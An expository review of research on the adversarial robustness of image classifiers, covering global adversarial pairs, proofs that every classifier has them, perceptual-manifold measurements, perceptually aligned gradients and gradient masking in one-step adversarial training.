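Adversarial training reduced the local attack rate by 87% on MNIST and by about half on CIFAR-10, but it hardly changed the global attack rate. Global PGD starting from noise also still succeeded in 99.58% of attempts on the adversarially trained MNIST network and 95.88% on the CIFAR-10 one. Local PGD did not change the label of any of the 10,000 noise images on either network, so the pairs that global PGD found must have been some distance from the starting noise.

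The results for average loss are more mixed. This loss measures how strongly the network's answers disagree on two inputs at most ε apart.

| Network | Global PGD, from test images | Global PGD, from noise | GEVMCMC, from test images | GEVMCMC, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 10.18 | 6.58 | 14.91 | 12.67 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 8.61 | 12.07 | 9.91 | 12.04 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 11.30 | 6.70 | 8.94 | 7.18 |
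| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 4.77 | 3.03 | 5.47 | 3.67 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training more than halved the average loss under global PGD for both kinds of start, a drop that Hu and colleagues do not discuss. If L is cross-entropy, a loss of 11.30 means the network gives one input's label a probability of about 1 in 80,000 on the other input, while a loss of 4.77 means about 1 in 120. The labels still differ, but the network's output changes less abruptly from one input to the other, even though the attack could move the pairs away from the data.

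The MNIST results from noise are better evidence for the view that the rest of the input space stays undefended. After adversarial training, the average loss almost doubled under global PGD but barely changed under GEVMCMC.

Hu and colleagues also show some of the pairs. In one case, the search began with noise and ended with two nearly identical images that could both pass for an 8 but that the network labeled differently. In other cases, it began with a correctly recognized picture and ended with two images whose labels differed from each other and from the original's. Pairs that look like real digits are the most persuasive part of the evidence, because a person would give both images the same label. Hu and colleagues show only a few such pairs and do not count how often they occur.

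### How much the attack rates can show

In the gray-value example, the search crossed the boundary in its second round and would have recorded a success in each of the next 98. Real searches probably do much the same, since nothing in the attack pushes a pair off a boundary once the pair lies across it. The 10,000 pairs come from 100 searches, so they are not independent, and an attack rate near 100% mostly means that the searches succeeded early.

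Adversarial training may have made global PGD's searches travel further before they found a pair, which would be modest protection. In 100 searches of 100 rounds each from CIFAR-10 test images, the attack failed in 29 of the 10,000 rounds on the standard network and in 174 on the adversarially trained one. If every search kept succeeding after its first success, the average search failed for 0.3 rounds on the standard network and 1.7 on the adversarially trained one. From noise, the averages are 1.7 and 4.1 rounds. Hu and colleagues do not give attack rates by round, so the totals could also come from one or two searches that failed in all 100 rounds.

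The local and global rates are not directly comparable either. The local attack took 30 gradient steps from each of 10,000 test images and had to end near an image with a known label. Global PGD took up to 6,000 steps from each of its 100 starting images and could end anywhere. The difference between 21.19% and 98.26% reflects the extra steps and the easier goal as well as any weakness far from the data.

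Nobody knows how low global PGD's success rate could be on a good network. The attack succeeded almost every time on all four networks, so its success rate could have shown only a very large difference in robustness. And if every useful classifier has global adversarial pairs, as Izza and Marques-Silva argue, a thorough search should find them in any network.

The adversarially trained networks were probably weak by current standards:

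- The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.005 is about 1.3/255, less than a sixth of the usual 8/255.
- Hu and colleagues generated the adversarial images for each pass over the data by attacking the network from the end of the previous pass. The usual method attacks the current network afresh for every batch.
- They do not report clean accuracy after adversarial training. An image that the network gets wrong without any attack would presumably count as a local success, so some of the 21.19% may be ordinary mistakes.

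Another difficulty is that the "meaningless" class adds a boundary between each real class and noise, so a pair labeled "7" and "meaningless" may only mark where a fading seven becomes unreadable. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of their pairs include this label.

Others disagree about whether such a test should include noise. Li and colleagues object that an input drawn evenly from the whole space is unlikely to be meaningful, so a failure on it may not matter. They would test only realistic inputs that a program generates away from real class boundaries. Global PGD does not draw its inputs evenly, but nothing keeps them near realistic images. On the other side, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally doesn't exist. A guarantee for every input would at least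 cover the meaningful ones. That argument is stronger for a network that passes the test than for one that fails it, because the failures may all be in noise.

### Other searches far from the data

Nobody appears to have repeated Hu and colleagues' experiment on a network trained at 8/255. The closest evidence comes from searches with different goals.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes an earlier attack that also starts from noise, but was tested on better-trained networks than those of Hu and colleagues. The attack changes random noise until a network becomes highly confident in a chosen class. A robust network should become confident only once the noise has turned into something recognizable. Two large CIFAR-10 networks, trained with PGD at the usual budget of 8/255, consistently assigned unrecognizable noise to real classes, with confidence as high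 as 99.99%. This supports the view that much of the input space is undefended, but it doesn't show whether such inputs were harder to reach than on a standard network. Salvatore and colleagues have since measured how large these confidently labeled regions are.

In the test based on pairs, the two inputs may lie at a boundary where the network is unsure anyway. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen removed this weakness by measuring the network's lead on each input, which is the gap between its highest class score and the next highest. They ask how large the lead must be to ensure that no change of size ε can alter the label anywhere in the input space.

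The search begins with 10,000 inputs that the network assigns to one class with a wide range of leads. A version of PGD then changes both the inputs and the perturbations to find an input with a large lead whose label still changes after a small perturbation. An exact solver continues from PGD's results and proves an upper limit on how large that lead can be.

Hu and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network, a small MNIST classifier with 100 neurons. At ε = 0.1, an attack could still change the label of some input whose lead was about 80% of the largest possible. The largest lead on any image in the dataset was 73%, so the network was more decisive about some vulnerable inputs than about any real digit. These figures are averages over classes. Among the 70,000 images in the dataset, the largest lead that an attack could overcome was only 42%. This is good evidence for one part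 of their argument, that checking a network only around real data can miss its worst weaknesses.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen did not test a standard version of the same network, so this result doesn't show that adversarial training failed to help. A standard convolutional network had a figure of between 49% and 59%, which looks better, but its scores were on a much larger scale. In raw scores, the vulnerable leads went up to about 2.7 on the adversarially trained network and to at least 19 on the standard one. If these scores are logits, a lead of 2.7 means that the network gives its first choice about 15 times the probability of its second, while a lead of 19 means near certainty. By that measure, the adversarially trained network was much less confident on its worst inputs. Because the networks have different designs, neither comparison shows whether adversarial training helped.

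All these searches are for labels that change too easily or for confident predictions on noise. A network can also keep the same label after the image has changed into something else. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started with a photograph of, say, a goose and moved it step by step towards another, such as one of a terrier. At each step they removed the part of the move that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The resulting pictures look like the terrier to a person, but the network still confidently labels them "goose".

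This worked on standard ImageNet networks and on networks adversarially trained at 4/255. For each starting photograph, Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured confidence across triangles formed by that photograph and two of the altered pictures. Average confidence in the original class was 0.56 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.83 for an adversarially trained one, even though the adversarially trained network was less confident about the original photographs. Adversarial training changed this network's predictions far outside the ε-balls, but by making the label too stable. A search for global adversarial pairs would count most of that region as robust. The pattern was less clear for DeiT-S, which has a different architecture and whose average confidence fell from 0.68 to 0.59 with adversarial training.

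## The case that no classifier can pass a global attack

A network can label a very large region of inputs "goose", but if it uses any other label, that region must have an edge, where two almost identical inputs get different labels. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that every classifier that takes real-valued inputs and uses at least two labels has a global adversarial pair for any ε above zero. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) had already made this observation in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept it too, and the disagreement is over what follows from it.

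### The proof

Suppose a classifier gives inputs a and b different labels. If we divide the straight line from a to b into equal steps no longer than ε, the label must differ between the two ends of at least one step, because otherwise a and b would have the same label. Those two ends are at most ε apart and have different labels, so they are a global adversarial pair.

This proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture or training, and it works for both L∞ and L2. It assumes every point on the line counts as an input. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, these points are blends of the two images. The blends are also valid images, though perhaps not ones a camera would record.

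Finding a pair is easy too. Izza and Marques-Silva give a classifier whose input is a single number. Its training data are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. Standard software fits a linear model that classifies all five correctly and switches from 0 to 1 at about 0.6946. A search for a pair starts with the inputs 0 and 1 and checks the label of their midpoint. That label matches only one end, so the search keeps the midpoint and the other end, then repeats.

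| Halving | Midpoint | Label | Pair kept | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 and 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0 | 0.6875 and 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.7188 | 1 | 0.6875 and 0.7188 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.7031 | 1 | 0.6875 and 0.7031 | 0.0156 |
| 7 | 0.6953 | 1 | 0.6875 and 0.6953 | 0.0078 |
| 8 | 0.6914 | 0 | 0.6914 and 0.6953 | 0.0039 |

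Four halvings are enough for ε = 0.1, which Hu and colleagues used on MNIST, and eight are enough for 0.005, which they used on CIFAR-10. The usual ε of 8/255 requires five. The same counts hold for images, because corresponding pixel values start at most 1 apart and each step halves all the differences. Each halving needs only one predicted label, whereas a step of global PGD needs gradients.

Pixel values in stored images have only 256 levels, so the line between two images is not continuous. The argument still works if ε is at least one gray level, which is 1/255 or about 0.0039. One image can be turned into the other in at most 255 steps, each changing every value by at most one level, and the label must change during one of those steps. Halving also works if each midpoint is rounded to whole levels, since the largest difference then falls from 255 levels to 128, 64 and so on, reaching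 1 after eight halvings. If ε is smaller than one level, no two different images are close enough to count as a pair, so every classifier passes.

The walk can also change one color value of one pixel by one level at each step. Getting from one CIFAR-10 image to another this way takes at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps. If the classifier gives the two images different labels, a binary search along the path finds two images one step apart with different labels in at most 20 halvings. Every classifier that gives any two CIFAR-10 images different labels has such a pair, however robust it is.

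### What an attack rate near 100% can show

In the one-number example, the boundary at 0.6946 is only 0.0054 from the training point at 0.7, so a local attack with ε = 0.01 changes that point's label. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 would favor a boundary between 0.5 and 0.6. A boundary at 0.55 would be 0.15 from the nearest training points, about 28 times as far. The new classifier would be much more robust, but it would still fail the global test, and halving would find a pair just as quickly.

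Robust and fragile networks can therefore both have global attack rates near 100%. Global PGD succeeded almost every time both before and after adversarial training, but the training could have moved the boundary a long way from the data or hardly at all. The attack rates alone do not support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the training gives almost no defense, although they don't show that it helped either.

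Izza and Marques-Silva ran a global test on 13 binarized neural networks, whose restricted weights make an exact search practical. They wrote two copies of each network as one logic problem and had a solver look for two inputs one step apart with different labels. Running on a laptop, the solver found such a pair in every network under both distances they tried, and 22 of the 26 searches took less than six seconds. Eight of the networks had been adversarially trained, judging by their names. The proof already guaranteed that these pairs exist, so the experiment mainly shows how little computation an exact search can need.

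The proof guarantees that at least one pair exists, which is far weaker than showing that a network is fragile everywhere. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines the stronger property, under which every input in a region can have its label altered by a small change. A single robust input in the region refutes it. Consider a classifier that labels an image "dark" if one particular pixel value is below 0.5 and "light" otherwise. It has global adversarial pairs, but under L∞ with ε = 8/255, only the 6% of possible images in which that value is close to 0.5 are vulnerable. Measuring how much of the input space lies near a boundary could therefore separate robust networks from fragile ones, even though finding a pair cannot.

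Under other distances, most of the space must lie near a boundary. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves this for any classifier and any class that covers at most half of all possible images. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, its formula implies that changing at most 85 of the 3,072 values can move about 98% of the images in such a class out of it. This is because most of a region in a space with thousands of dimensions lies close to its surface. However, the 85 values may change by any amount, and almost all of these images look like noise. The theorem is also not useful for L∞, where the change it allows approaches the full pixel range, so it cannot explain the results of Hu and colleagues, who used L∞.

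### The average loss as a better measure

The proof concerns labels and doesn't limit how gradually the network's probabilities change. If a network gives two inputs different labels, then on the first input it gives the second input's label a probability of at most one half. The cross-entropy loss for the pair is therefore at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A network whose output changed slowly enough could keep the loss near this minimum at a boundary between two classes. The loss can thus reveal differences between networks that the attack rate cannot.

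When global PGD started from test images, adversarial training reduced the average loss from 11.30 to 4.77 on CIFAR-10 and from 10.18 to 8.61 on MNIST. If L is cross-entropy and only two classes have non-negligible probability, a loss this large nearly equals the difference between their logits. The drop on CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence of some protection, although 4.77 is still far above the minimum.

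The highest loss that any of Hu and colleagues' global attacks found also fell, from 13.55 to 10.89 on CIFAR-10 and from 24.93 to 19.59 on MNIST. However, the attacks may just have searched the adversarially trained networks less effectively.

The loss also depends on how confident a network is in general. Doubling every logit would raise the loss of most pairs without changing any labels, so an adversarially trained network could have a lower loss just because it is less confident overall. A fairer test would compare the loss on pairs with the network's confidence on ordinary images, which Hu and colleagues do not report.

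MNIST searches that started from noise gave the opposite result, with the average loss rising from 6.58 to 12.07. Yet the noise images became much harder to attack locally. Local PGD changed the label in 49.44% of attempts on the standard network and in none on the adversarially trained one. Both networks were trained on noise as the "meaningless" class, so this is not evidence of protection on unfamiliar inputs. One possible explanation is that the adversarially trained network classified both noise and digits with very high confidence, so its output had to change abruptly somewhere between them. Checking this would require the pairs' labels. Whatever the cause, adversarial training can apparently make a network's output change more sharply in some parts of the input space while making it smoother in others.

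### When a pair is a fault

Even a perfect classifier would have global adversarial pairs. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail inside an ε-ball. Its prediction for an altered input may differ from the correct label of the ball's center, or from the correct label of the altered input itself. If the correct label changes inside the ball, a classifier that is always right fails by the first standard but passes by the second. The two predictions in a global adversarial pair differ, but both may be correct.

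The same is true of people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels images on a screen and always gives a repeated image the same label. This person acts as a classifier, so they have boundaries too. Dai and Gifford point out that a few thin lines can turn a meaningless image into a recognizable drawing, even though they alter few pixels. A vision system that matched human judgment should therefore respond to some small changes.

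Still, a better network could avoid some pairs, such as those that look like clear digits. Every network needs a boundary, but the proof doesn't require it to run through clear digits. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the two closest images from different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set are 0.212 apart under L∞, almost seven times the usual ε of 0.031. In MNIST they are 0.737 apart, compared with an ε of 0.1. A boundary could therefore pass between the classes without touching the ε-ball of any training image.

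Yang and colleagues also prove that a suitable classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest possible member of any class. Nobody can build it exactly, because the full set of possible 4s is unknown and unrecorded images may lie closer together than the recorded ones. But the impossibility proof does not apply to a pair of images that are both plainly a 4, so the objection based on clear digits still stands.

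Another objection is that a good model should be unsure near its boundary. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture that a network labels "dog" with 95% confidence and, after a slight change, "cat" with 60%. The change does no harm if the system rejects any answer below 80%, but it would if the network were confident in "cat". The proof does not require a network to be confident on both sides of a boundary, so this objection also stands, and several newer definitions of global robustness exclude low-confidence inputs for this reason.

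The losses that Hu and colleagues report don't show how often the network was confident about both images of a pair. Their recommendation to train against global adversarial pairs also needs a narrower goal, because training cannot remove every pair from a useful classifier. It might make the changes gentler or move them away from recognizable images.

### Whether certification is futile

Izza and Marques-Silva also claim that attempts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They start from a published definition under which a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily guarantee that its prediction stays constant in some region around that input. They take "any input" to mean every possible input. The one-number classifier then fails the definition, because inputs arbitrarily close to 0.6946 get different labels. By the same reasoning, they say it is an error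 to certify this classifier based on its training points, and they reject the robustness results of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verification tools.

This conclusion does not follow for ordinary local certificates. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines local verification as proving that the label cannot change within ε of one given input. For the one-number classifier, a certificate at 0.7 with ε = 0.005 would mean that every input from 0.695 to 0.705 gets label 1, which is true regardless of the label at 0.6946. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) measures a network's robustness as the share of inputs in a dataset that receive such a certificate, and this measure does not cover every possible input. Izza and Marques-Silva are right that these certificates don't establish global robustness, but a true statement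 about 10,000 test images is still useful.

They anticipate the reply that only realistic inputs matter, and raise several objections. People have to infer what is realistic from a tiny fraction of the input space, and an unlikely input can still occur. Verification tools also check every point in a ball, including very unlikely ones, so it seems inconsistent to consider only likely inputs as centers. But restricting the centers this way matches how a local attack works, since the attack starts from a realistic image and the altered image need not be realistic.

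Researchers have not settled which inputs global robustness should cover. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found no agreed definition. Some definitions cover every pair of inputs, while others summarize local robustness over a set of test images. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) uses the term for robustness across the data distribution, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that designers ideally want to understand all the "relevant" ε-balls. The impossibility proof applies only to the definition that covers every pair of inputs, because a boundary can run through parts of the input space where no realistic image lies.

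The choice of which attacks to test should depend on what an attacker can do. A pair of noise images with different labels is of little use to someone who wants a stop sign misread, so a test for that threat can reasonably leave it out. An attacker who can choose the starting image is harder to dismiss, because they can look for a recognizable picture that is rare in the training data, and a certificate for the test images gives no guarantee about that picture.

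## The case that the protection reaches beyond the training points

Adversarial training never uses the test images, yet the resulting networks resist many attacks on them. If the test images lie outside the ε-balls of the training images, some of the protection must extend beyond those balls.

Most CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the ε-balls around the training images. Yang and colleagues found that every test image is at least 0.220 away, under L∞, from every training image of a different class, but training images of the same class could be closer. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, gave each test image the label of its nearest training image under L∞, and the label was wrong for about 82% of them. (Their table labels this figure "accuracy", but their text describes a high error rate, and the same column gives 95% for the harder CIFAR-100.) When the label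 is wrong, the nearest training image belongs to a different class, so every training image must be at least 0.220 away, which is seven times the usual ε.

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network classified 45.8% of the test images correctly under PGD. Even if those included all of the 18% that lie within seven radii of a training image, more than a quarter of the test images would be farther away and still withstand the attack. Near-copies can't explain this, since *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that only 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images have one in the training set.

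Much of the protection is limited to the training images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a network that correctly classified the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack but had a robust accuracy of only 47% on test images. Those test images come from the same source as the training images, and Zhang and colleagues found that robustness falls as test images get farther from the training data. Robust accuracy on a test set therefore shows that protection extends beyond the balls around the training images, but not that it extends to noise or unfamiliar pictures.

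Adversarial training changes a network's answers on images from classes it wasn't trained on. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, trained CIFAR-10 networks without one of the classes, such as airplanes, and then tested them on that class. No available label was correct, so they counted how often a network chose the label of the nearest training image in L2 distance. Standard networks did so 24% of the time and adversarially trained ones 36%, compared with about 11% for random guessing among the nine classes.

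These pictures were far outside the regions that training had made robust. In 186 of the 190 cases checked, across several datasets, fewer than 2% of the unseen pictures were as close to their nearest training image as that image's own nearest adversarial example. But the effect was not universal. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, agreement was 4% for both kinds of network. The experiment shows that training has distant effects, but not that they protect the network, because it measured agreement with the nearest image rather than resistance to attack.

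### Inputs that make a network confident

Salvatore and colleagues studied the whole input space by asking which inputs make a network confident. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9:

PM(c) = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The perceptual manifold for "cat" contains the cat photographs that the network is sure about, but also any noise that it is equally sure is a cat. The set is far too large to list, so they sampled it:

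1. Draw every value of the image at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of ln p(c | x) with respect to the image.
3. Take a step in that direction, then clip every value to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability of class c exceeds 0.9, then stop and keep the image.

This is a non-local search, since it starts from noise and no ε-ball limits how far it can go. With up to a million samples, they then estimated how many directions the images vary in. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples' covariance matrix give the variance along D perpendicular directions, and the participation ratio combines them:

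PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Three directions with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of 3²/3 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 12²/102, or about 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

Salvatore and colleagues found that the participation ratio tended to fall as robust accuracy rose across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Averaged over the classes, it was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class.

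| Robust accuracy | What the samples look like | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Noise for every class | About 3,060 on average |
| 43% | Noise for every class | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
| 60% | Recognizable dog and horse, otherwise mostly noise | Dog 307, horse 289 |
| 71% | Recognizable horse, dog and deer, otherwise mostly noise | Horse 140, dog 133, deer 80 |

Adversarial training may have changed how these networks behave far from their data. The training attacks stay within 8/255 of a training image, yet the networks came to respond differently to searches that begin in pure noise. The change seems to come late, though, since a network with a robust accuracy of 43% resists many attacks near photographs but is still confident about noise in every class.

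Salvatore and colleagues emphasize the remaining gap more. Even 250 dimensions is 25 times the figure for photographs, and volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. For example, with ten distinguishable positions along each direction, 10 directions allow 10^10 combinations and 250 directions allow 10^250. They conclude that even the most robust networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than a person would.

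That calculation wrongly treats the participation ratio as a true dimension. A network's confidence changes continuously, so any image above the 0.9 threshold has a small region around it that is also above the threshold. Every perceptual manifold on CIFAR-10 therefore has close to 3,072 dimensions, except for any lost where pixel values are stuck at the edge of their range. The ratio measures how unevenly the samples spread across those dimensions. The noisy samples are more direct evidence that a gap remains.

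The pattern also appears on ImageNet, where Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, while photographs of one class had a ratio of about 20. More robust networks had lower ratios, and their samples began to show textures and parts of objects.

### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

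The search stops as soon as the network is confident enough, so a sample may keep most of the noise it started from. This seems to explain almost the entire result for the standard network. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues report for that network. Their appendix also shows that the variances for standard networks cluster near 0.1 in all directions, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12 (about 0.083).

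If the search on a standard network started from photographs, it would presumably stop close to them, and the participation ratio would be near that of photographs. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs, but they report only how far it travelled, not the dimension of the samples. The drop from 3,060 to 250 may therefore mostly reflect how far each search had to travel.

Distance is better evidence of protection. The average squared L2 distance from the starting noise to the sample was close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones, which belong to the most robust networks. Two random noise images are 512 apart on average by this measure, so for those networks the search changed the image more than replacing it with another random one would have. Searches for "truck" that began from photographs of other classes covered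 slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with the distances from noise. As with DeepFool, these distances are all upper bounds.

### Confidence and correlation

The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 is harder for robust networks to reach. They are usually 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. Many ordinary photographs therefore fall outside a robust network's perceptual manifold, and a search for an image that reaches 0.9 will tend to travel further. As with the loss under global attack, a network could score better on this measure just by being less confident overall.

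Salvatore and colleagues do not report how the CIFAR-10 results change with the threshold. Their ImageNet results don't resolve this, because the threshold there, 0.8, is still above the usual confidence of robust networks. The comparison would be fairer if each network's threshold were set at its typical confidence on real photographs.

The results are also correlations. The 18 networks come from different research groups and differ in more than their robustness, and nobody trained them specifically to have low-dimensional manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues support a causal link with a toy model in which the manifold is a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, where D = 3,072 is the dimension of the input space. This term falls from about 512 to 0 as d rises from near zero to D. The model shows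 why a higher-dimensional manifold could bring a class closer to every input, but real perceptual manifolds need not resemble ellipsoids.

Earlier work by two of the same researchers found a relation in the opposite direction. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat slices of the input space for inputs that a network classifies confidently. If slices with only a few dimensions meet a class region, that region must have a high dimension. These regions had higher dimensions in networks that were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions, and lower dimensions in networks trained on shuffled labels, which cannot classify new images.

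This does not contradict the newer result, because Fort and colleagues used a different measure and studied a different kind of robustness. But it does mean that a low dimension is not by itself a sign of human-like perception in a network.

### Recognizable gradients and generated images

The gradient of a class score has one number per input value, so people can view it as a picture. This picture usually looks like noise for a standard network, but for an adversarially trained network it tends to highlight the parts of the object that a person would consider relevant. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

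The difference grows when an attack follows the gradient a long way. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) compares targeted attacks on a standard and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using a budget large enough for visible changes. The attack added visible features of the target class only on the adversarially trained network. Lower confidence alone does not easily explain this, since rescaling the logits would not change the direction of a logit's gradient.

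Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this property to generate images. They fitted a normal distribution to the training images of a class, drew a starting image from it, and ran PGD on that image to lower the loss for the class. An adversarially trained ImageNet network with only 45% accuracy produced varied, recognizable pictures this way.

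Santurkar and colleagues compared these pictures with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. Their pictures had a better Inception Score (259 against 233), which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. Their pictures did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4), which measures how much generated images differ from real ones. The researchers suggest that the Inception Score is high partly because their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which can also fool the classifier that does the scoring.

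Their starting images already had the average colors and rough layout of the class. That may be one reason the results look much better than the samples of Salvatore and colleagues, who started from uniform noise.

A controlled experiment with human viewers gives stronger evidence that adversarial training causes the change. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) altered white noise until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a real photograph. People then viewed the resulting images and picked the object from 16 categories. They did little better than chance on images matched to the late layers of standard networks.

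Adversarial training made these images significantly easier to recognize, though still harder than photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit came from the attacks. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, however, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable images (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Adversarial training seems to bring a network's responses closer to human vision even far from the data, but robust accuracy poorly predicts how much closer.

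Whether a search finds recognizable pictures also depends on the search method. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained recognizable pictures from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without adversarial training. They built each picture as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels and adjusted all the layers together, adding noise and random shifts. Plain gradient ascent on the pixels gives noise with CLIP, as Salvatore and colleagues also found. Noisy samples therefore do not show that a standard network's confident regions contain only noise. Adversarial training makes recognizable pictures easier to reach by plain gradient ascent.

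### Why the gradients become recognizable

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found perceptually aligned gradients without adversarial training, in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. An explanation of these gradients should therefore not depend on the details of PGD.

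Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the idea that natural images lie on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. At any photograph, some small changes stay on the surface, such as a slight turn of a dog's head, while others leave it, such as pixel noise. The gradient splits into an "on" part along the surface and an "off" part perpendicular to it. A penalty on the size of the gradient then splits the same way:

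loss + λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

The network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell dogs from cats, so shrinking g_on tends to raise the classification loss. Shrinking g_off raises it much less, because classifying the training images doesn't require comparable sensitivity perpendicular to the surface. The penalty applies equally in all directions, so training mainly removes g_off. The gradient that remains points mostly along the surface, so it looks like a change from one natural image to another.

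Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by estimating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then added random noise along the surface or perpendicular to it. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to the perpendicular noise. Stronger training reduced this sensitivity but left sensitivity along the surface about the same. Even stronger training reduced both, but accuracy dropped steeply. The networks' gradients most resembled those of a separate image generator when the robust training was of intermediate strength.

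The experiment supports the account near real images, though Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge they have no rigorous proof that robust training must have this effect. It is less clear why the effect should extend to noise. In a linear model trained with a penalty on the squared weights, a change perpendicular to all the training images does not affect the score, and this holds at every input because the weights are the same throughout. But a deep network's gradients vary from input to input, and Srinivas and colleagues measured its sensitivity only around real images.

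## Does the protection depend on how the attacker searches?

Adversarial training could raise robust accuracy around photographs in two ways. It could remove adversarial examples from the ε-balls, or it could leave them there but stop the training attack from finding them. In the second case, an attacker would still succeed by searching differently, for example by starting from many random points, ignoring gradients or beginning at a distant image. Only the route of such a search is non-local, since it still has to end within ε of the test image.

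### How one-step training can fail

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that one-step training can teach a network to make the attack produce weak perturbations rather than to resist strong ones. A one-step attack such as FGSM relies on the slope of the loss at the original image staying the same across the ball. Training can therefore lower the loss under attack through gradient masking, which means bending the loss surface close to the image so that the slope there points the wrong way.

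Suppose an attacker can move a single number by up to 1 in either direction. The loss rises from left to right, except within 0.1 of the starting point, where it falls. FGSM follows the slope at the starting point, so it moves 1 to the left and ends at the lowest loss in the range. If the attacker first takes a random step of 0.5, the loss at the new point rises to the right. A second step of 0.5 in that direction reaches the highest loss if the first step was also to the right. Otherwise it returns to the start, and the attacker can try again.

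Tramèr and colleagues tried this on an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained against a one-step attack. They allowed changes of up to 16/256 and used half of that for the random step. The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified.

| Attack | Standard network | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
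| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The network looks almost fully protected when tested with the attack used in training, but most of that apparent protection disappears if the attack starts with a random step. After training, a random first step away from the image helps the attacker more than a first step along the gradient. The average gradient near the images is larger than on the standard network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss has not become flat there.

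Attacks transferred from another network also suggested masking. One-step adversarial images made for a different, standard network caused an error of 36.3% on the adversarially trained network, compared with 26.6% when the same method attacked that network directly. Full access should help an attacker, so the direct attack was probably failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

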